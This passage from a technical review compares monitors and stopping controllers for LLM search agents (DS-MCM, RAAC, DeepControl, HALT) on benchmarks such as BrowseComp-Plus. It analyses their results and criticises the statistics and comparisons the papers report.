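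Sun and colleagues tested DS-MCM with three open-weight agents on BrowseComp-Plus, BrowseComp-ZH and two broader sets with more varied tool use, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA. They mainly compared it with a critic model that reviewed every step but used no entropy measures or memory. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Agent | Monitor | BrowseComp-Plus | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench | GAIA |
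|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | None | 51.0 | 38.0 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| | Critic at every step | 55.0 | 42.0 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| | DS-MCM | 62.0 | 45.0 | 74.0 | 71.7 |
| MiroThinker 8B | None | 21.0 | 31.0 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| | Critic at every step | 24.0 | 30.0 | 64.0 | 63.0 |
| | DS-MCM | 26.0 | 34.0 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 5.0 | 21.0 | 42.0 | 40.9 |
| | Critic at every step | 22.0 | 27.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 |
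| | DS-MCM | 29.0 | 35.0 | 53.0 | 47.2 |

DS-MCM scored highest in all twelve comparisons, beating the critic by 2 to 8 points. This consistency is better evidence than any single gain because the samples were small. Sun and colleagues used 100 random questions each from BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830, and BrowseComp-ZH, which has 289 according to *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026). They explained the sampling by saying, wrongly, that the sets contain thousands of questions.

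Tongyi's rise from 51% to 62% is a gain of 11 questions. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. Comparing the runs question by question would be more precise, and Sun and colleagues report that this gain is statistically significant. But they also report that MiroThinker's rise from 31% to 34% on BrowseComp-ZH is significant. With one run per question, a net gain of three questions can't give a p-value below 0.125, even if no answer got worse, so at least this second report of significance is hard to explain.

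Qwen3-30B may have gained so much on BrowseComp-Plus simply because it searched too little without a monitor. In the tests of *BrowseComp-Plus*, the similar Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question, even though its prompt told it to use the search tool. Any critic that kept such a model searching would help a lot, which fits the jump from 5% to 22% with the plain critic. Sun and colleagues don't report how the monitors changed the number of searches or the rate of premature stops.

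They also conclude that Tongyi with DS-MCM beats several commercial systems on average, but at least one comparison rests on an error. They list Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.4% on BrowseComp-Plus. That figure matches the model's citation coverage in *BrowseComp-Plus*, which reports an accuracy of 28.67% with the same embedding model. The commercial systems also date from 2025, and the scores for GPT-5 and o3 come from the full set of questions, not the sample of 100.

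DS-MCM was faster than the critic because it reviews only flagged steps. It added 3–7% to the time per question, compared with 12–22% for the critic. For Tongyi on BrowseComp-Plus, DS-MCM added about 22 seconds to a run of nearly nine minutes, while the critic added 62. These figures exclude the one-time work of collecting 500 runs and using GPT-5.2 to turn their steps into lessons.

### Which part helps

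Sun's team also removed each part in turn on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Version | Tongyi | MiroThinker | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 51 | 21 | 5 |
| Critic at every step | 55 | 24 | 22 |
| DS-MCM without memory | 53 | 23 | 23 |
| DS-MCM without searching entropy | 57 | 24 | 25 |
| Full DS-MCM | 62 | 26 | 29 |

Without memory, DS-MCM did about as well as calling the critic at every step. Choosing when to call the critic therefore saved time but didn't make the answers more accurate. Most of DS-MCM's advantage came from the memory. No version combined the memory with calling the critic at every step, which would have shown whether the fast monitor contributes anything besides speed.

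The experiment also doesn't show that the memory is useful because it comes from experience. GPT-5.2 wrote the lessons, and it is a stronger model than the critic that reads them. A fixed page of advice from GPT-5.2 might have helped as well, and comparing it with the memory would settle the question.

DS-MCM's fast monitor needs searching entropy to compare confidence with evidence; without it, the monitor uses only reasoning entropy. With searching entropy added, the three agents answered 5, 2 and 4 more questions correctly out of 100. If the runs are independent, the average gain of 3.7 points is about the size of its standard error, so this test gives only weak support to the central idea of comparing confidence with evidence.

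A threshold of two standard deviations and two memories per pool also gave the best results on BrowseComp-Plus when Sun and colleagues varied these settings. If they chose them after seeing those results, the main score is slightly too high.

### Corrections that do harm

A correction can rescue a failing run, but it can also derail a good one. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the net effect as:

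$$\Delta=p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

Intervention helps only if $p>d/(r+d)$, where $p$ is the share of tasks the agent fails without intervention, $r$ is the share of those failures that intervention corrects, and $d$ is the share of successes that it turns into failures.

They trained a critic to predict failure from individual steps, labelling every step with its run's outcome, as DS-MCM does. The critic was accurate, with an AUC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, neither method improved any of the three agents, and the best variant cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38.5%. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded. On a household task that agents nearly always failed, the same interventions raised success by up to 2.8 points.

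Tongyi failed 49% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without a monitor, and DS-MCM raised its score by a net 11 points. If DS-MCM made none of the right answers wrong, it corrected 22% of the failures. If it made 10% of the right answers wrong, it corrected 33% of the failures. Sun and colleagues report only the net gain, so a user can't tell how many right answers became wrong. The critic that runs at every step lowered the score by about a point in four of its twelve comparisons. In three of those four, the agent already answered more than 60% of the questions correctly.

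Two annotators reviewed 100 flagged steps, and a correction counted as reasonable only if both approved it. By that measure, 73–80% of DS-MCM's corrections were reasonable, compared with 59–69% of the plain critic's. At least a fifth of DS-MCM's corrections therefore remain in doubt, so developers would do well to follow Vasudev and colleagues' advice and first run 50 to 100 tasks with and without the monitor.

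### Finding the faulty step

Sun and colleagues also tested the slow monitor on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the benchmark. The task is to find the earliest step whose error caused the failure (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026). Step accuracy is how often a method picks that exact step. Agent accuracy is how often it picks the right agent, which is easier because one agent may take many steps.

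The benchmark has one part with handcrafted teams and another with automatically generated teams. When the monitor was tested on one part, its memory came from the other, so it couldn't look up the same failures. The table shows step accuracy without and with the memory-based monitor.

| Critic model | Handcrafted | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% → 22.4% | 14.3% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.2% → 15.5% | 19.0% → 44.4% |
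| GPT-4o | 5.2% → 22.4% | 14.3% → 38.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.6% → 24.1% | 27.0% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5 | 19.0% → 29.3% | 14.3% → 50.8% |

Agent accuracy rose in seven of the ten comparisons and stayed the same in three. The gains in step accuracy are large, but part of them may come from how the model reads the log. In one setting of *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, switching from reading the whole log at once to reading it step by step raised step accuracy from 12.5% to 25.5%. The slow monitor is built to judge single steps, and Sun and colleagues don't say how the models without it read the log.

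Even with the monitor, the critic usually missed the faulty step in handcrafted teams. Qwen3-30B, the critic in the search experiments, found it 15.5% of the time. The critic's advice can still help a few steps after the error, since a search agent can drop a candidate at any point before it answers.

### Lessons from lucky runs

Labelling every step by the final outcome saves human effort, but it mislabels many steps. When the agent stopped early on novelist A, its searches confirming the port, the ship and the prize were sound, yet the memory would record each as a failure. If the first search had turned up B and the agent had answered without checking, the memory would record that answer as a success. GPT-5.2 would then have to describe what was good about it, and the slow monitor could later give that description to an agent in a similar position.

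Ko and colleagues and Wang and colleagues examined runs that ended in right answers and found that such cases are common. The straight line has the same weakness, because the fast monitor learns what is normal from all the steps of successful runs, including lucky ones. Sun and colleagues defend the labels as a way to capture broad habits. The benchmark gains suggest that the lessons help on balance, but they can't show whether the memory encourages guessing.

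Changing the source of the memory made little difference to the scores. Sun and colleagues first built the memory from 500 runs on BrowseComp, which is also the source of BrowseComp-Plus's questions. They excluded the test questions, but the remaining ones share the same style. When they built the memory from GAIA instead, Tongyi scored 60% on BrowseComp-Plus and MiroThinker 25%, only one or two points lower than with the BrowseComp memory.

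The value of a memory may depend on the harness. Zhou and colleagues gave one model a fixed memory from an earlier year's mathematics competition and tested it on the next year's problems in three harnesses. The memory helped in one and hurt in the other two. Those harnesses stored and retrieved past work in different ways, so the test doesn't isolate the cause. DS-MCM has been tested in only one kind of harness, a ReAct loop.

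### Models that hide their probabilities

Calculating reasoning entropy requires the token probabilities from the agent's reasoning. Developers can get these from an open-weight model but often not from a closed one. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround in which an open model reads the text and supplies its own probabilities. However, these measure the second model's uncertainty rather than the agent's. The second model may assign a low probability to an obscure name even if the agent has just read it on a reliable page.

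*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a similar two-level design that uses the confidence an agent states in words. The system keeps each statement of confidence and its explanation in the agent's context, and triggers a slower review only when needed. The design works with closed models, but stated confidence is poorly calibrated on hard search questions.

### Coherent but misleading evidence

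An agent can also be confident and wrong because its sources are wrong. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with 100 tasks whose answers the agent had to piece together from several records. In one task, the agent had to find which supplier held a safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. *DRNOISE* then added one false document, such as a trade review that names a different supplier, and kept all the true records.

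The false document lowered accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that did well without it. These models switched to the false answer on 73% to 98% of the tasks they had solved. GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record on every task, but the false document led it to stop early. Its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of runs that found a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%.

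The agents used the same family of embedding model as DS-MCM and retrieved five documents per search, as it does. Nobody has tested DS-MCM on these tasks, but its fast monitor would probably miss many of the errors. A false review of a supplier and that supplier's delivery records concern the same subject, so they may well fall in one cluster. Searching entropy would then be low, and the monitor would treat a confident wrong answer as normal. The slow monitor's memory might hold a useful lesson about checking summaries against records, but the critic reads it only after a flag.

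A critic that examined the evidence itself would have a better chance. A general instruction to verify retrieved evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document from 12% to 28%. Instructions to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised it to 67%, although their author knew what kind of false document to expect. GPT-5.4 answered 91% of questions correctly when it received all the records at once, along with the false document.

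Long reports have the same weakness. In Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, a single misleading document raised the share of reports that endorsed a false conclusion from 0% to 54.7% on average. Yet five models with search tools had each classified every one of these documents as misleading when asked to check it directly. A research agent has to decide for itself to check a document, and its own confidence gives it little reason to do so.

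## Controllers that track new documents and covered criteria

DS-MCM compares an agent's reasoning with its latest search results, so it can't detect when the last five searches all returned the same pages. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Retrieval-Aware Agent Controller (RAAC), which keeps track of earlier results. After each search, RAAC measures how many of the results are new and how much of the question the evidence covers. It then lets the agent continue, gives it a new direction or stops it.

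### Asking for an answer at every step

Soudani and colleagues first studied when agents could have answered. They ran seven agents for up to 100 steps, with five documents per search. At each step, the harness copied the conversation, told the copy that it had run out of room and asked for its most likely answer. The copy could reply "no candidate" if there was too little evidence. The original run continued without this exchange in its context. This answer-now probing estimates how accurate an agent would have been if it had stopped at each step.

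They also measured recall at each step $t$, which is the share of the relevant documents $D_g$ that the agent had retrieved so far:

$$R_t=\frac{|D_g\cap D_{1:t}|}{|D_g|}$$

On BrowseComp-Plus and two other question sets, recall rose quickly and then flattened. Accuracy, which was measurable only on BrowseComp-Plus, came close to its final level within several steps for five of the agents. Of these, AgentCPM-Explore tended to stop once it had the answer, while the other four kept searching. GLM-4.7 and Tongyi DeepResearch improved gradually throughout. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) similarly reports that, for three agents including GPT-5, each further tool call uncovered fewer of the facts that the question required.

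A flat average doesn't show which runs should stop. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) similarly probed Search-R1 on 200 HotpotQA questions. Of Search-R1's 523 searches, 27.3% came when the probe already gave the right answer. On 10 questions, the probe was right at some point but the final answer was wrong. With hindsight, Luo could have removed a quarter of the searches without losing a right answer.

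In practice, a stopping rule can't use that hindsight. Luo trained a small model to judge when the evidence was sufficient and tested it on 800 other questions. It reduced searches by only 3.7% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. It stopped 69 runs early, and in 27 of them the probe's answer at that point was wrong.

*HepUKE* (2026), a system for physics research, uses a probe during the run. After each round of retrieval, a small model turns the history into a probability distribution. The controller combines the stability of that distribution with the expected gain from another round and the number of searches so far. It stops once the combined score passes 0.7 and at least two rounds have run. However, an agent that has settled on the wrong candidate would also produce a stable distribution.

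### RAAC's four signals

RAAC doesn't use the probe. It calculates four signals from the searches. Let $D_t$ be the documents that search $t$ returned, $e_t$ the embedding of its query, $e_x$ the embedding of the original question and $C$ the list of criteria, which correspond to constraints:

$$\text{Nov}_t=\frac{|D_t\setminus D_{1:t-1}|}{|D_t|}\qquad\text{Cov}_t=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}W(c,t)$$

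$$\text{Div}_t=1-\cos(e_t,e_{t-1})\qquad\text{Sim}_t=\cos(e_t,e_x)$$

Novelty (Nov) is the share of results that no earlier search returned. Coverage (Cov) is the average of a weight $W$ over the criteria, where $W$ is 1 for a fully covered criterion, 0.5 for a partly covered one and 0 for an uncovered one. Div measures how much the current query differs from the previous one, and Sim measures how close the current query is to the original question.

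Claude Sonnet 4.5 updates the coverage, reads the recent signals and chooses an action. Its prompt contains no numerical thresholds, but it puts novelty first:

- Continue if novelty is moderate or high, whatever the coverage.
- Intervene if novelty has fallen over several searches, especially if the queries are nearly identical. A very low similarity to the question can also justify this.
- Stop if novelty has stayed near zero for many searches. Full coverage strengthens the case for stopping, while uncovered criteria favour intervening.

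To intervene, the model explains why the search is stuck and writes a different query, which the harness runs. After the search stops, the agent writes its answer from the evidence it has.

The next table applies these rules to an invented run on the novelist question. The actions in it are one interpretation of the prompt, and a language model could choose different ones.

| Step | Search | Nov | Cov | Div | Sim | Likely action |
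|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Novelists who were ship's doctors | 1.0 | 0.25 | – | 0.6 | Continue |
| 2 | A's biography | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Continue |
| 3 | A's siblings | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Continue |
| 4 | A's siblings, reworded | 0.0 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Intervene |
| 5 | Novelists with a composer sibling | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Continue |
| 6 | B's biography | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Continue |
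| 7–9 | Reviews of B's books | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Continue |
| 10–15 | The same reviews again | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Stop |

At step 4, novelty has been falling, the query has hardly changed and the sibling is still open, so the controller intervenes. Its new query leads to B at step 5.

Coverage also reaches 1.0 at step 5, although the agent has not yet confirmed all four facts for anyone. It has confirmed the port, the ship and the prize for A, and the sibling for B. Unlike the Epistemic Ledger, coverage doesn't track each candidate separately, so it doesn't show which facts are missing for each one. In this run, novelty happens to be high enough to keep the agent searching until it finds the missing facts in B's biography.

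The agent could answer after step 6, but the reviews are new documents, so the controller lets the agent read them until they start to repeat. RAAC would therefore allow much of the over-search in the original example.

### Results for seven agents

The table shows BrowseComp-Plus results without and with RAAC. Soudani and colleagues call the relevant documents "gold", but their average of 6.1 per question matches the broader evidence set that Liu and Zhu describe.

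| Agent | Correct | Recall | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Report | 11.7% → 12.0% | 18.6% → 30.5% | 14.4 → 18.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.0% → 26.4% | 43.0% → 50.7% | 28.3 → 27.0 |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 30.5% → 29.7% | 40.1% → 48.0% | 29.6 → 21.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.0% → 34.9% | 55.9% → 59.2% | 50.3 → 36.8 |
| ReAct | 35.7% → 39.1% | 60.9% → 62.6% | 35.3 → 25.4 |
| WebWeaver | 47.8% → 51.3% | 64.9% → 67.2% | 75.0 → 50.7 |
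| Tongyi DeepResearch | 37.9% → 47.9% | 48.4% → 59.0% | 77.8 → 33.6 |

On average, accuracy rose by about 3 points and agents made 14 fewer searches. Tongyi accounts for over two fifths of both improvements. Without it, the average gain is about 2 points, with about 9 fewer searches. Tongyi may have gained so much because it often fills its context window without answering, which stopping earlier would prevent.

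AgentCPM-Report normally stops very early. RAAC made it search more and raised its recall by 12 points, but its accuracy barely changed. AgentCPM-Explore lost 0.8 points. On NeuCLIR, a set of 74 complex topics with documents translated from Chinese, Russian and Persian, RAAC halved the number of searches AgentCPM-Explore made and cut its recall from 52.1% to 42.5%.

Stopping can also make an individual run find fewer relevant documents. Among the BrowseComp-Plus runs that RAAC stopped, 18% found fewer than the same agent did without RAAC, and 35% found more. Some of these differences would occur between any two runs of the same agent.

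Part of the improvement probably comes from the model behind the controller. Five of the agents run on models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes new queries for them. In one example, Tongyi had to identify an actress jailed with her husband over a play they produced in the early 1970s. On its own, it spent 89 steps on general queries and found nothing relevant. The controller inferred that the country was probably under political repression. It tried Turkey, then Greece under the military junta, and the second query returned five relevant documents. Tongyi answered correctly after 13 steps. Background information about Greek history mattered here as much as detecting the repeated results.

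ReAct and WebWeaver each gained about 3.5 points even though they already ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a stronger model can't fully explain the gains.

RAAC added roughly 10% to the time agents spent on reasoning and retrieval, but saved much more time by reducing the number of searches. It may not save money when a large commercial model supervises an agent with 4 billion parameters.

### What each signal contributes

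Soudani and colleagues also ran RAAC with fewer signals, always keeping the similarity to the question. These are averages over the seven agents on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Signals | Correct | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| No controller | 31.2% | 44.4 |
| Novelty, coverage and query difference | 34.5% | 30.5 |
| Novelty and query difference | 33.6% | 28.0 |
| Coverage and query difference | 28.0% | 15.1 |
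| Novelty only | 31.5% | 23.8 |
| Query difference only | 34.3% | 41.6 |

Query difference alone gave almost all of the accuracy gain but saved only about three searches. This is probably because near-identical queries are enough to show when an agent needs a new idea, while novelty mainly helps the controller decide when to stop.

A controller that tracked covered criteria but not new documents cut searches by two thirds, but left accuracy 3 points below that of agents with no controller. An agent can have some evidence on every criterion and still not know the answer, so high coverage is a poor reason to stop while searches are still finding new documents.

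Coverage also depends on the quality of its list of criteria. BrowseComp-Plus questions include their criteria, but for NeuCLIR a language model had to write them. Average recall on NeuCLIR was 45.2% with no controller, 43.3% with all the signals and 46.6% with all except coverage. On LegalSearch, a private set of legal questions, the figures were 43.4%, 44.0% and 47.9%. The main results for these two sets leave coverage out, which makes RAAC look somewhat better than it would if its designers had chosen the signals in advance.

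Novelty was the best signal for separating searches that found a new relevant document from those that didn't. This is partly true by definition, because a search that returns nothing new can't return a new relevant document.

### DeepControl

Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, use similar signals to train an agent. Their method, DeepControl, scores the usefulness of each search $l$ as the average of its novelty $N_l$ and its effectiveness $E_l$:

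$$U_l=0.5\,N_l+0.5\,E_l$$

RAAC treats any document that hasn't appeared before as new, even if it repeats the content of an earlier page. DeepControl compares the text instead. For each passage, it takes the average similarity to the five most similar earlier passages and subtracts this from 1. $N_l$ is the average of these values over all the passages the search returned.

Effectiveness depends on $S_l$, the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the right answer after the search:

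$$E_l=\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{S_l-S_{l-1}-0.3}{2.7}\right)\right)$$

Suppose a page about B's sister has a novelty of 0.4 and raises $S$ from −4.0 to −2.2. Its effectiveness is about 0.56 and its utility 0.48. A reworded search for A's siblings that returns familiar biographies might have a novelty of 0.1 and no effectiveness, so its utility would be 0.05.

The controller intervenes in two situations:

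- If utility stays below 0.2 for two searches in a row, it tells the agent to stop searching.
- If the agent tries to answer after two searches with a utility of at least 0.3, and $S$ is still −2.0 or lower, it orders one more search. At −2.0, the model gives each token of the right answer a probability of about 14%.

Applying these rules requires knowing the right answer, so the controller works only during training. Its availability falls from 90% of practice runs to 50%, then 20%, then none. The agent loses reward if it ignores an instruction. After training, the agent decides alone. DeepControl also teaches the agent to choose how much to read. It shows the title and first sentence of each passage, and the agent can open the rest.

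Across seven question sets, the 7-billion-parameter agent gave exactly correct answers to an average of 47.9% of questions. This is 4.8 points above the stronger of two Search-R1 versions, which scored 43.1%. The 9.4-point gain that Xiong and colleagues report is over the weaker version. The 3-billion-parameter agent scored 41.1%, compared with 32.5% for the better Search-R1 version of that size and 32.8% for an agent given the same training without a controller.

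Removing the stop and continue instructions lowered the smaller agent's average to 37.4%, and removing the control over detail lowered it to 35.0%. These averages were calculated from the scores for each question set, because the paper's averages for these versions don't match those scores. A version that replaced the right answer with changes in the model's beliefs scored 37.3%. That version matters most for live monitoring, where nobody knows the right answer, but Xiong and colleagues used it only for training.

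They also tested whether the trained agent stopped at the right time. When they forced one more search after it had decided to answer, accuracy fell from 53.3% to 51.8% on Natural Questions and from 40.2% to 38.1% on HotpotQA. When they removed its last search, accuracy fell to 40.1% and 29.4%. So the agent usually stopped after a useful search and before an unhelpful one. It averaged only 1.6 searches on Natural Questions and 2.4 on HotpotQA, so these results are little evidence of how well it would decide to stop after 30 searches.

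### When the signals mislead

New documents can be irrelevant, as the reviews of B's books were. This is common in long runs, since most search episodes add no new evidence even when they return unfamiliar pages. DeepControl's utility has the same weakness. A passage with a novelty above 0.4 scores over 0.2 even if it doesn't help at all, so it keeps the search from stopping.

Low novelty is also normal late in a run. In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,482 runs by Tongyi DeepResearch with ten results per search. On average, 7.6 of the ten results were new in the second search, but only 3.9 per search were new from the eighth onward. A fixed novelty threshold that suits the third search would therefore raise false alarms by the tenth. RAAC has no fixed threshold, but its controller is prompted to treat the same drop in novelty as more significant late in a run, which could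 add to the false alarms.

Repeated documents can still be useful. Chen and colleagues also collected runs with a search tool that filled its results with unseen documents and listed repeats separately. In runs that ended in right answers, 26.7% of useful visits were to documents that an earlier search had returned but the agent had at first passed over. With a tool like this, RAAC would have to count repeats before the tool separated them, or novelty would always be close to 1.

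Suppose A's biography names the engineer as an only sibling, but the agent missed that line at step 2. When the biography comes back at step 4, its novelty is zero, so RAAC would issue a new query, even though rereading the page would rule A out. Coverage can't flag the missed line either, because it has no value for a criterion that the evidence contradicts. The prompt for writing a new query includes the agent's recent reasoning and queries, but not the documents.

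Retrieving a document also doesn't mean that the agent has read it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, but their two agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. RAAC would count that page as new whether or not the agent opened it.

When novelty stays near zero, the search may be finished or stuck. Steps 4 and 10–15 of the novelist run look almost the same without coverage, which shows that at step 4 the agent still has to find a sibling. But coverage can also keep a finished search going. In another of Soudani and colleagues' examples, Tongyi identified Edward Norton by about step 29. One clue depended on where the director of his first film had gone to university, which no document in the collection contained. RAAC kept proposing new directions for about 30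 more steps, and the agent gave the right answer at step 63, compared with step 32 without RAAC. A record of failed searches for that fact would have been a better basis for stopping.

Stopping the search doesn't guarantee a usable answer either. In a different run, RAAC quickly led Tongyi to the short film *Lipstick*, then stopped it during a final check. The agent's response never named the film, so it was counted as wrong, although Tongyi had answered correctly without RAAC. In a more extreme case, Pagadala and colleagues gave an agent based on Nvidia's Nemotron model the decisive passage at the start. In 19 of 51 runs, the agent searched until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and then returned nothing, even when the harness removed the search tool and asked for a final answer.

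## When continuing corrects an early conclusion and when it does not

More searching corrects a wrong conclusion only if the agent looks for something that could overturn it. Liu and Zhu describe a question asking for the bird of an unnamed state. The clues were a capital building that ranks fifth in height, population growth of 2.1%, the year the governor married, and a border with a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean the state could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted every other clue to fit, and answered Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 tested possible states and capitals against the clues and reached Idaho and its mountain bluebird.

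Kimi K2.6 found the answer in 37 searches. GLM 5.1 ran 38 without discovering its mistake, and telling it to keep searching would probably have produced more support for Uttarakhand.

Settling on one candidate early can help because it gives the agent something specific to check, as long as the agent drops the candidate if the check fails. Across all 830 questions, GLM 5.1 was right on 109 that Kimi K2.6 got wrong, and Kimi K2.6 was right on 68 that GLM 5.1 got wrong.

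### Where failed runs go wrong

In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight agents. Annotators marked the critical error in each run, the earliest decision that put the run on course to fail and that, if corrected, would have made a right answer attainable. In 45.9% of runs, this error fell in the final third, compared with 33% if the errors were spread evenly.

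In a quarter of the failures, the right answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text. In 83% of those cases, or about a fifth of all failures, the agent had already retrieved it by the time of the critical error.

The most common cause, at 27.2%, was poor handling of candidates, such as settling on one too early or failing to compare it with others. Another 22.8% of runs never searched for the decisive evidence, and 19.1% accepted a candidate that broke a stated condition. The Uttarakhand run would probably belong in the last group.

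Agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the critical error without repairing it. The collection contains only failures, so it excludes runs that made the same mistake but recovered and answered correctly. The average therefore doesn't show that later searches rarely repair errors. The collection also leaves out failures that annotators couldn't explain from the run itself, which may be why missing evidence accounts for a smaller share here than retrieval gaps did for Liu and Zhu.

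Among the eight agents, those that made more tool calls had a smaller share of failures caused by missing evidence (correlation −0.88). The share was 29% to 33% for the agents that searched least and 16% to 19% for those that searched most, which failed mainly by mishandling candidates and conditions. Eight agents is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that extra searching helps agents find evidence much more than it helps them judge it.

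### HALT

A monitor that knew which evidence was missing could send an agent back to search only when there was something left to find. Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, built a monitor that checks the evidence for each reasoning step separately:

1. Before the search starts, write one claim for each step that the question requires.
2. After each search, have a small verifier model compare every claim with every new sentence. It labels the pair "match" if the sentence supports the claim, "partial" if the sentence is related but doesn't establish it, and "null" otherwise.
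3. Keep the best label that each claim has received so far.
4. Stop when every claim has a match.

With claims $c_1,\ldots,c_K$, a verifier $V$, all sentences $E_i$ retrieved by search $i$, and the order null < partial < match, the rule is:

$$\hat y_k^{(i)}=\max_{s\in E_i}V(c_k,s),\qquad\text{stop when }\hat y_k^{(i)}=\text{match for every }k$$

Suppose the question is where novelist B's composer sister was born. The two claims to check are that a page identifies the sister and that a page gives her birthplace. B's biography names her, which settles the first. A review of her concerts only partially matches the second, so the search continues until a page gives her birthplace.

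HALT has no label for evidence that contradicts a claim, and a match is permanent. If one page gave the sister's birthplace and a later page gave a different one, the claim would stay matched. The Epistemic Ledger, by contrast, can record that a claim has been refuted.

Annotated claims used the benchmarks' labeled supporting facts, which a monitor wouldn't have in ordinary use. Generated claims came from a 3-billion-parameter model that was given only the question. They are vaguer because the question doesn't name a person whom the agent has yet to find.

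### Fewer searches, more tokens

Roh and Han tested HALT on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. The agent used Self-Ask, a method in which the model breaks a question into follow-up questions, and could search up to eight times. Each search returned three sentences from a small collection that always contained the necessary evidence. A separate model then read the retrieved sentences and wrote the answer. The accuracy scores measure how well that second model answered from those sentences, not whether the searching agent revised an early conclusion.

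The table gives results for an agent with 3 billion parameters, compared with its full runs.

| Question set | Searches saved, annotated claims | Searches saved, generated claims | Accuracy change, annotated | Accuracy change, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 37% | 17% | +1.5 points | +0.3 points |
| HotpotQA | 45% | 18% | −0.9 points | −0.1 points |
| MuSiQue | 20% | 2% | +0.3 points | −0.1 points |

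Stopping earlier could save many searches because this agent kept searching until it reached the limit on 78% to 88% of questions. On HotpotQA, simply stopping every run after three searches would have given much of the same benefit as HALT. Accuracy was 29.4% with that limit and 29.7% for HALT with annotated claims, which averaged 3.15 searches. HALT did better on 2WikiMultihopQA, with 19.9% accuracy after an average of 3.46 searches, compared with 18.4% for a limit of three and 18.7% for a limit of five.

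HALT saved time but used more tokens. On 100 timed HotpotQA questions, the average time fell from 47.4 seconds to 30.9 with annotated claims and 40.6 with generated ones. The text processed by the verifier raised the net token count by about 5,000 to 8,500 per question, but the verifier reads in parallel, which is much faster than generating tokens one by one. The net count overstates the extra processing because it leaves out text the agent would have reread in the searches it skipped.

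### Runs forced past an early stop

A larger agent, with 7 billion parameters, had the opposite problem. It nearly always stopped by itself. On 51% of HotpotQA questions, 64% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 79% of MuSiQue questions, it stopped before the evidence matched every annotated claim. Roh and Han reran these questions with a harness that overrode the agent's decision to stop and continued each run until every claim had a match or the agent had used all eight searches.

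On the 511 flagged HotpotQA questions, accuracy rose from 16.2% to 32.3%, a net gain of about 82 correct answers. Using all eight searches regardless of coverage gave 31.1%, or about six fewer correct answers. Most of the gain therefore came from searching more, and stopping at full coverage mainly avoided searches that added nothing.

Accuracy rose by 26.2 points on the 290 questions where the agent went on to find support for every claim, and by 2.7 points on the other 221. The larger gain seems to come from finding the missing evidence, but the two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty.

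Easier questions can't explain the whole gain, since the figures compare each question with its own result at the early stop, and a question that was already right adds nothing. But difficulty could explain part of the gap between 26.2 and 2.7 points. The agent probably found the missing evidence more often on questions with clear wording and distinctive names, which would also have been easier for the model that wrote the answers. The other 221 questions might therefore have gained less than 26.2 points even with full evidence.

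The gap also comes partly from how the benchmark is annotated. Its annotated claims describe the facts from which the answer was derived, so a run that matches them all has usually retrieved the answer itself.

Pagadala and colleagues ran a better test, which supplied the missing evidence and kept the questions the same. They gave two search agents either the decisive passage or a neutral one at the start of about 25 BrowseComp-Plus questions. The decisive passage raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. So missing evidence does cause wrong answers, although the effect varies greatly between models.

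It is less certain whether HALT can find the runs that need more evidence. Roh and Han forced only flagged runs to continue, so their results do not show whether flagged runs benefit more than unflagged ones. With generated claims, the gain across all 1,000 HotpotQA questions was 7.1 points, nearly as large as the 8.2 points with annotated claims. But only 114 of the 511 forced runs reached full coverage with generated claims, and the rest used up their searches. Running all 511 to the search limit would have gained about 7.6 points, slightly more than using generated claims. The test with generated claims also appears to use the same 511 questions, in which case Roh and Han still used annotated claims to select which runs to continue.

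### Continuing after the evidence is complete

HALT's stopping points also show what happens when an agent continues after its evidence appears complete. The next table compares the 3-billion-parameter agent's answers at the point where HALT would have stopped it with its answers at the end of the full run. All four tests used annotated claims. For 2WikiMultihopQA, the number of right answers lost is calculated from the reported net change.

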